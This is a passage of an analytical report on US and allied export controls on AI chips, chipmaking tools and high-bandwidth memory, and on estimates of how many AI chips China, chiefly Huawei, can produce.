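| Baidu | not broken down | not broken down | 43,000 |
| BYD | not broken down | not broken down | 4,000 |

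That leaves about 358,000 chips for other customers. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Alibaba had asked for about 950,000, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received everything they requested.

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as about 1.3, so the approved chips come to between 880,000 and 1.16 million H100-equivalents, roughly the size of xAI's Colossus 2 in August 2026. Under the volume condition, Nvidia and AMD could deliver them all only after shipping about 1.76 million of the same models to American users.

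Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The list mainly affects Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew that version, and added them again in June, after BIS had approved the licenses. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so McGuire's criticism is strongest for Tencent's 150,000 chips, about 17% of the total.

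Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, when Beijing loosened its own block on imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland.

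In November Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, and much less the quarter before. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that these sales include all licensed chips of the H200's generation. At the H100's release price of $34,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $20 billion. Unless the price was far lower, either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales or the reported stock is too high. Tens of thousands is a safer estimate of the chips delivered than hundreds of thousands.

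On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Kress did not say why shipments had stopped or for how long. As of early December 2026, the January policy still allows BIS to approve H200 exports to China, but Nvidia is not shipping the chip there and Beijing restricts its import.

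BIS has also restricted indirect access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 19 rule that restricts chip sales to data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, and requires licenses for sales to five more countries. Some members of Congress also want a say over direct sales. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would require the government to notify Congress of any sale to adversaries of chips at or above the H20's level, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, but Congress has not enacted it.

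### How large a gap the limits allow

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip sold in the United States with the best one Nvidia could export to a restricted country. The top American chip in their data is the Blackwell-generation B300, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 56,000. Its TPP is 23.6 times that of the H20. With the H200 as the exportable chip, the ratio falls to 3.54.

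The 2022 rule also allowed a gap of 3.54, because the H800, which Nvidia could then sell freely, has the same TPP as the H200. The H200 is the better chip because it keeps the full link speed, which Nvidia cut on the H800. For an approved buyer, the December 2025 decision is therefore more generous than the original controls.

Both gaps depend on 4-bit arithmetic, which the B300 can do and the H200 cannot. IFP estimates that the B300 is three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers. Its 8-bit score is therefore two-thirds of its top score, which reduces the gap with the H200 to about 2.4 times. When IFP wrote in December 2025, developers were not yet known to train large models in a way that benefited from 4-bit arithmetic, so the smaller figure was then better for comparing the chips for training.

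Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by purchasing more of them, so cost matters as much as speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that a dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much TPP as one spent on H20s, and 2.57 times as much as one spent on H200s. Measured at 8-bit precision, the B300's advantage over the H200 would be about 1.7 times. IFP reaches a similar result by another method, estimating that a Chinese company could build a training cluster of H200s as capable as an American one for about 50% more money.

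These are peak figures for single chips, and they leave out memory. They also rest on the assumptions that the controls work and that no other company sells a comparable chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-center chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, so the gap under a fixed limit of 21,000 will widen quickly. Nvidia's Rubin chips are already two generations newer than the H200.

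### Arguments for and against selling the H200

Supporters of the sales expect them to bring in money that American companies can invest, but the amounts so far have been small. The $2.4 billion was about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the quarter, and a 25% charge on all of it would yield $600 million. Because TSMC's advanced lines are fully booked, Nvidia could also sell most of what it makes to other customers. The revenue argument is stronger for chips already in stock. Nvidia planned to fill its first Chinese orders from stock, with 40,000 to 80,000 H200s, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

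The administration put more weight on keeping Chinese developers on American technology. Trump said the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had argued that the controls fueled Huawei's rise. In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement on the January rule, Kessler said controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips keeps writing software for CUDA, while one that has to buy from Huawei pays Huawei and helps it find and fix faults in its software.

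IFP replies that this works only if American chips replace Chinese ones. It expects Huawei to sell everything it can make, because Chinese demand far exceeds Chinese production and Beijing requires some buyers to use domestic chips. Each H200 would then add to China's computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. IFP also expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in volume because Beijing had not restricted it, but Beijing later limited imports. Those limits suggest that Chinese officials, at least, think the H200 could take sales from domestic chips. They also mean that Washington alone cannot keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's technology.

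White House officials also believed that Huawei had nearly caught up, according to press reports that the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted in a letter to the Commerce Department. The officials had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. If so, withholding an older chip would achieve little. The committee answered that Huawei gets such results by linking more and more of its weaker chips. CloudMatrix uses 384 chips to match the NVL72's 72, more than five times as many, and Huawei has trouble making chips.

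The main argument against the sales is that they would shrink the American lead in total computing power. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. With unlimited H200 sales, the advantage would fall to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and on the use of 4-bit arithmetic. The January rule partly limits this effect by capping sales at half the American volume, and BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips requested. Deliveries have been too small to change the ratio much, but the advantage could shrink further if Beijing lets in the chips waiting in Hong Kong and Nvidia resumes shipments.

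IFP also warned that H200s for China would use the same memory, foundry lines and packaging as Blackwell chips for American customers. BIS wrote the supply certification to keep exports from taking that capacity. The certification is hard to check because it depends on what a foundry would have made otherwise. When every line is full, a newly made H200 takes the place of another chip, so only H200s already in stock clearly meet the requirement.

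Other critics worry about who will use the chips. At a House hearing in January 2026, a defender of the rule said that BIS would approve no chips for military users. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, called the policy a strategic mistake and cited a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The conditions rely heavily on the buyer's screening of its customers. In 2022, BIS justified controlling all of China partly because it could not reliably tell civilian from military users there, and it has not explained why that is easier now.

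In a July 2025 letter about the H20, Moolenaar proposed a different limit, which would allow only chips slightly better than the best China can produce in quantity and would rise as Chinese chips improve. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers anything they could not soon get at home. By IFP's figures, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, so whether it falls within this limit depends on how many 910Cs Huawei can make. The White House reportedly used an estimate of a few million in 2026, which would make the H200 a modest step up. IFP expected China's total output of AI computing power that year to be 1 to 2% of America's, and on that estimate the H200 would be far over the limit.

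## Limits on chipmaking tools, memory and foundries

A buyer who cannot import enough AI chips can have them made, either in plants at home or by a foundry abroad. The United States and its allies limit the chipmaking machines and memory that China can import, and the United States also limits the chips that foreign foundries may make for Chinese designers.

### Why older machines mean fewer chips

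The number of working chips that a plant makes in a month is

*N* = *W* × *D* × *Y*

Here *W* is the number of wafers (discs of silicon that each hold many chips) the plant finishes, *D* is the number of chips that fit on a wafer, and *Y* is the yield, the share of chips that work. A plant with older machines finishes fewer wafers because each one takes longer. Its transistors are larger, so fewer chips of a given power fit on a wafer, and a larger share of those chips fail.

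Lithography accounts for much of the loss. The plant coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a machine projects a pattern onto it. Chemicals wash away part of the film, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath. The plant repeats this for dozens of layers. The finest lines that a machine can print in one pass have a half-pitch of

*R* = *k* × *λ* ÷ *NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor *k* depends on the plant's skill and cannot fall below 0.25.

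The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light and reach a numerical aperture (NA) of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion. Their resolution limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometers, and plants reach about 38 in practice. Standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light with an NA of 0.33 and reach about 13 nanometers.

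Names such as "7 nanometers" label a generation of chips and do not measure any particular part. The finest wires on a 7-nanometer chip have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometers, and those on a 5-nanometer chip about 14. An EUV machine can print either in one pass. A DUV machine has to print every other line, then print the missing lines after the plant has etched the first set and coated the wafer again. One DUV pass can print a half-pitch of 38 nanometers, and two passes can reach 19, which is enough for a 7-nanometer chip. A 5-nanometer chip needs at least three passes, and usually more, because further passes have to cut the lines to length.

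Another method prints the lines once, deposits a thin wall on both sides of each line and then removes the line, leaving two walls in its place. This needs fewer lithography passes but more deposition and etching, so controls on deposition and etching machines matter to a plant that has no EUV.

Every extra pass occupies machines that could be working on another wafer, uses up chemicals and adds a chance of dirt or misalignment. Small failure rates compound quickly. Suppose a chip has 20 fine layers and each pass ruins 1% of the chips that were still good:

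- With EUV, the plant makes 20 passes, and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the chips survive.
- With DUV and four passes a layer, it makes 80 passes, and 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%, survive.

The DUV plant makes four times as many passes as the EUV plant and gets a little over half as many good chips, so each good chip takes about seven times as many passes. DUV machines work faster than EUV machines, which makes up for some of the extra time. The plant can also improve with practice. If it halves its failure rate per pass to 0.5%, about 67% of its chips survive the 80 passes.

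Reported yields show a similar gap. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites industry insiders' estimate that advanced chips made with older lithography tools have a yield of about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Blablová and Rahman (2025) put the yield of SMIC, China's largest foundry, below 50% at 7 nanometers and TSMC's at 90%. These figures are rough because yield also depends on a chip's size and design.

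DUV machines can make advanced chips. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips with them, and SMIC now uses them for Huawei's Ascend 950. But China's chipmakers may be near the limit of the method. David Dai of the broker Bernstein said they "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools.

### The tool controls, 2019 to 2025

The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. Washington could not simply block the sale itself, because the EAR normally covers a foreign-made machine only if American parts exceed a set share of its value, and the machine then in question fell below that share. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte and that the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The Dutch government let the export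 license lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine.

The October 2022 rules left a similar gap because they restricted American toolmakers much more than Japanese and Dutch ones. Japan and the Netherlands narrowed it in 2023. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion DUV machines. SMIC already had some of the ASML machines by then. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC widely uses machines of the NXT:2000i class, along with Nikon's NSR-S631E, in its 7-nanometer production.

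In October 2023, alongside its new chip limits, BIS issued a separate rule on chipmaking tools. It extended US export controls to two older ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, when they were bound for advanced chip plants in China. The rule applied to machines with any American content, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licenses for the two machines, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington.

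On December 2, 2024, BIS tightened the controls again. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new entries on the Commerce Control List and eight revised ones, covering memory, tools and related software. BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules, one for tools bound for China and other arms-embargoed countries and one for tools going to certain listed companies. A machine built in Singapore with American technology could need a US license even if it contained few American parts. BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose controls it considered comparable.

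Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes a new exception in the December rule that lets American companies supply less advanced plants under strict conditions. It also describes eight "red flags" that should make an exporter suspicious of a deal.

In 2025 the Commerce Department ended the standing permission that let TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix send tools to their Chinese plants without individual licenses, effective the following year. It said it would grant licenses to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them. Samsung and SK hynix had the most at stake. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) cites Bernstein figures that their Chinese plants made about 15% of the world's NAND flash and 10% of its DRAM. Sanjeev Rana of the brokerage CLSA expected the plants to become much less competitive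 over time, even with licenses.

### The limit on high-bandwidth memory

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China depends on imports for most of it. The December 2024 rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), put HBM on the control list as 3A090.c. The test is

*Memory bandwidth density* = *B* ÷ *A*

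where *B* is the data rate of a memory stack in gigabytes a second and *A* is its area in square millimeters. A stack with a density above 2 needs a license. The H100's five stacks together deliver 3,350 gigabytes a second, or 670 each. A stack covers about 110 square millimeters, so its density is about 6, three times the limit.

The foreign direct product rule extends the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the Korean makers. The control did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, so it did not stop Nvidia from selling the H20. A Chinese company that designs its own chips has to buy separate HBM stacks, which BIS restricted. The control therefore restricts Huawei, which designs its own chips, much more than Chinese companies that buy finished ones.

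Bloomberg reported the planned controls on HBM exports in August 2024, four months before they took effect. A think-tank report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* concludes that this gave Huawei ample time to stockpile HBM legally. Any stockpile is finite, however, and Epoch AI now considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

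### What China can still buy

The controls distinguish between machines, plants and suppliers, so a good deal of trade continues. In early December 2026 the position was roughly as follows:

| Item | Access for Chinese plants |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | None |
| ASML's NXT:2000i and newer DUV machines | Only with a Dutch license, since 2023 |
| ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i DUV machines | Only with a Dutch license, since 2024 |
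| American tools and servicing | Normally refused for advanced plants, allowed for many others |
| Servicing by ASML and Tokyo Electron | Allowed, even at advanced plants |
| HBM sold separately | Normally refused |
| Foreign chemicals and materials | Still arriving in volume |

Chinese companies have bought many of the chipmaking tools that the controls still allow. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times, before their share of its revenue fell to 19% in the first nine months of 2026. By one estimate they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned a combined $19 billion in revenue from China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, although direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34%. The companies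 may have supplied more of their Chinese customers from factories in other countries.

Many of the machines went to plants that make ordinary chips. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and household electronics. But a DUV immersion machine bought for that work can also print 7-nanometer layers if the plant runs enough passes, and after delivery foreign governments have little control over where in China it is used. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have received tools worth tens of billions of dollars, and that both still get chemicals and materials made only by foreign suppliers.

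Chipmaking tools need constant servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' plants to calibrate tools and replace parts. Some experts expect that China's advanced tools would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk doubts it, since most of the service engineers are Chinese and could do the same job for a Chinese employer. Spare parts would be harder to obtain. DUV machines use up their laser light sources, which come mainly from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, or Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute.

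### The Huawei dies made at TSMC

A Chinese designer can avoid the shortage of tools by having its chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. US rules have barred Huawei from doing this since 2020, but a foundry can refuse Huawei only if it knows Huawei is the customer.

TSMC made many dies (the bare chips, before packaging) for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. Investigators who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B found that its main die matched the ones made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it followed the rules. Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that the US investigation could lead to a fine of more than $1 billion.

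The think-tank report estimates that more than 2 million dies were made for Huawei's shell companies, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the number above 2.9 million. SemiAnalysis reckons that is enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, with two. Both figures come from outside analysts, but either would make the episode one of the largest known failures of the controls. Huawei got a supply of good dies while SMIC was still struggling to make its own.

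In November 2024, the US government directed TSMC to halt shipments of 7-nanometer AI chips to customers in mainland China. Macao News' *China's tech firms brace for more restrictions* reported that other Chinese chip designers were waiting anxiously to learn whether phone and car chips would also be restricted.

### What a foundry must check

In January 2025 BIS replaced the emergency order with a general rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), the agency was worried that some designers had misrepresented their chips' performance and purpose to the foundries. The rule reverses the starting assumption. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that a logic chip of the 16/14-nanometer generation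 or finer is a controlled data-center chip, unless it can show otherwise in one of these ways:

1. A designer whom BIS trusts vouches for the chip's performance. BIS calls such designers "approved" if it has reviewed and listed them, and "authorized" if they meet certain conditions, including where they have their headquarters.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and Macau, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
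3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list attests to the same thing.

The transistor count is useful because a foundry can estimate it from the silicon, whereas it must rely on the designer for a chip's speed and purpose. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far above the 30 billion limit, and most phone processors are below it. But a designer could keep each chip just under 30 billion and link many together, as Nvidia did with chips just below the 2022 limits.

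BIS narrowed these options in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 and also restricts data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foundry or packaging company can no longer use its own attestation for a designer located in, or ultimately owned from, China or many other countries on US watch lists. The same applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. For those designers, a transistor count below 30 billion is no longer enough. The designer generally needs approved or authorized status itself; otherwise, the chip needs a license.

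BIS also required a license to ship any other designer's controlled chips anywhere in the world, even to buyers in allied countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorized and so face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

Foundries reacted within days. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* relays a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments while they applied for licenses. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit Kunlun, and TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. ChinaTalk names ByteDance and Baidu among the companies affected, but Asianet Newsable notes that the Financial Times did not establish that either was. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments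 to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held back chips for non-Chinese designers.

TSMC has not confirmed the reported pause in shipments, and The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) found no figure for the number of shipments or the length of the delay. An industry insider told the Financial Times that phone chips would probably get their licenses, though slowly. It is unclear whether Chinese data-center chips will get licenses, and no one has measured how many passed through the old attestations. The reviews foundries must now carry out may give a first count.

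### Where the allies stand

The United States still restricts its own toolmakers more than Japan and the Netherlands restrict theirs. One objection is that controls by a single country move sales to foreign rivals without denying China anything. Servicing is the clearest example, since Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service tools at advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may. ChinaTalk reports that servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income.

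ASML's rising sales after 2022 are weaker evidence than they seem for the objection that export controls shift sales from American toolmakers to foreign rivals. No American company makes comparable lithography machines, so ASML took few of those sales from an American rival. Chinese plants also had good reason to buy early in case the rules tightened. Lost sales are more likely in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials. Even there, the $19 billion that American companies earned in China in 2025 suggests that the losses were far from total.

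The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to all of China, regardless of which chips the buyer makes. It would also restrict every plant of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. Allied governments would have about eight months to adopt matching controls, including an extension in the Senate text. After that, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule. A later president could not relax them without Congress.

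A countrywide ban would be easier to enforce than one that depends on what a plant makes, because officials would not have to find out which plant a machine ends up in. But it would also stop China from adding plants for 28-nanometer chips, which carmakers elsewhere rely on. Hindustan Times adds that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. Amuse on X objects that the president bargains better with allies when Congress has not fixed the terms, and cites the 2019 Dutch decision as an example.

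The bill moved close to passage in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators softened the servicing provision so that ASML and other foreign toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted tools rather than face an outright ban.

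The Dutch government has campaigned against the bill since June. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua recounts a Politico report. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination on equal terms. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15.

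## How many AI chips China can make

China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) now limits how many AI chips it can make, because Chinese plants can produce many more processor dies than Chinese companies can pair with HBM. Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Together they would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than xAI's Colossus 2 data center had in August.

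### The smaller of two numbers

The number of finished chips that a designer can get in a year is

*Output* = min(*W* × *D* × *Y* ÷ *d*, *S* ÷ *s*) × *P*

The first term is the number of chips that the supply of processor dies allows in a year. It is a plant's annual output of working dies (wafers × dies per wafer × yield) divided by *d*, the number of dies in each chip. The second term is the number of chips that the memory supply allows, where *S* is the number of HBM stacks the designer can get and *s* is the number each chip needs. The smaller term sets the limit, and *P* is the share of chips that survive packaging.

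Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has eight HBM stacks and two dies of about 665 square millimeters each. A standard 300-millimeter wafer fits about 80 dies of that size. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers or finer in 2026, or 720,000 a year, and called the figure conservative.

Yield is harder to pin down. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one, and yield drops exponentially as the die grows. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips come out good. With the same density of defects, only about 18% of 665-square-millimeter dies would. The 70% is an assumption, but it gives a plausible total for the processor term:

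720,000 × 80 × 0.18 ÷ 2 ≈ 5.2 million chips

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had high-bandwidth memory for every die that China's advanced lines could produce. SMIC uses only a small part of its capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, since phone processors are smaller and yield better. Even a tenth of the capacity would be enough for half a million 910Cs.

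Memory limits production to far fewer chips than the supply of processors does. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. At eight per chip, that is enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or 200,000 if a fifth of the packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes. Even with 7 million stacks, Huawei could build only 875,000, or 700,000 after packaging losses.

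Changing a single assumption about timing can turn one of those figures into something close to the other. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's capacity for HBM will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Applying the year-end rate to all of 2026 gives 360,000 wafers. But a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If capacity grew steadily, that is at most about 110,000 wafers. Epoch AI found that correcting for the growth in capacity and the delay cut its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

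### How Huawei got to 1.5 million

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). SemiAnalysis's forecast for the year was too low. It had expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than the 805,000 SemiAnalysis counted for 2025, unless more foreign HBM reached China.

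Some of the difference came from stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the last month before the deadline. The rest came mostly from a chip that doesn't use HBM.

Huawei sells two versions of its current chip, the Ascend 950, because running a model involves two different jobs. Prefill, or reading the user's prompt, takes a lot of arithmetic. Decode is writing the answer one piece at a time, and the chip has to reread the model from memory for every piece. The 950PR is for prefill. It probably uses memory similar to the low-power kind in phones, with half the 910C's bandwidth, and CXMT can make that kind in volume. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode and training. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable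 for leading models, but had not allowed for a chip that only handles prefill.

The table below shows Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026. The last column multiplies each count by the chip's peak speed relative to an H100, which is about 0.76 for the 910C and 0.5 for the 950.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
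| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, and the exact mix is also uncertain, but chips with Chinese HBM account for only about a seventh of the computing power. If the 2025 chips that were not 910Cs were the older, single-die 910B, Huawei's output that year was about 550,000 H100-equivalents. On that assumption, computing power rose by about 60% in 2026, while the number of chips rose by almost 90%.

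The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. Huawei ships HBM of its own design but has not named the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is Chinese-made.

### SMIC, CXMT and the smaller producers

SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20%, and the ratio to stay at roughly two to one through 2030, because SMIC has no EUV machines. Chinese engineers have built partial EUV prototypes, but these are most likely far from reliable or fully working, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in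 2026* (2026). Epoch AI does not expect usable Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

Huawei has adapted by making its dies smaller. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters, so its specifications are weaker than the 910C's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025) took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Smaller dies may also be the best use of a poor process. With the defect density from the phone-chip example, a wafer yields about 14 good 910C dies, enough for seven chips, or about 50 good 950 dies, enough for 25. Each 950 does two-thirds as much arithmetic as a 910C, so a wafer of 950s provides more than twice the computing power of a wafer of 910Cs.

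SMIC may not stay Huawei's only manufacturer. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and is building its own plants through a network of related companies. SemiAnalysis also cites reports that these plants' combined output could overtake SMIC's during 2026. Another chip designer, MetaX, said its C600 chip entered mass production in May on an entirely Chinese manufacturing process, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

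The memory maker CXMT has started risk production of HBM3E, the generation that made up most HBM sales in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* (2026). Risk production is an early stage in which a maker runs wafers before customers have approved the product. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon are testing samples and could use the memory in products in 2027.

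Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to people quoted in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Tests also showed performance closer to the previous generation, HBM3. Making HBM3E also uses wafers that CXMT could have turned into ordinary memory, which is in short supply. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times what it was a year earlier (Global Times, 2026).

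Other designers compete with Huawei for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, T-Head, Baidu and others expand. The shortage has already raised prices. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX increased their prices by 20% to 50% in 2026, The Standard reports.

### Ascend chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei updated its AI chip plans in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives the specifications for the 2027 chips, and the Turkish site DonanımHaber's *Huawei'nin hedefinde Nvidia'nın çip imparatorluğu var* (2026) gives those for later chips, which Huawei may still change. The table converts the chips' arithmetic speeds into total processing performance (TPP).

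| Chip | Available | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 56,000 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | about 140,000 | 22 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 32,000 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | about 32,000 | 14.4 |
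| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 112,000 | 38.4 |

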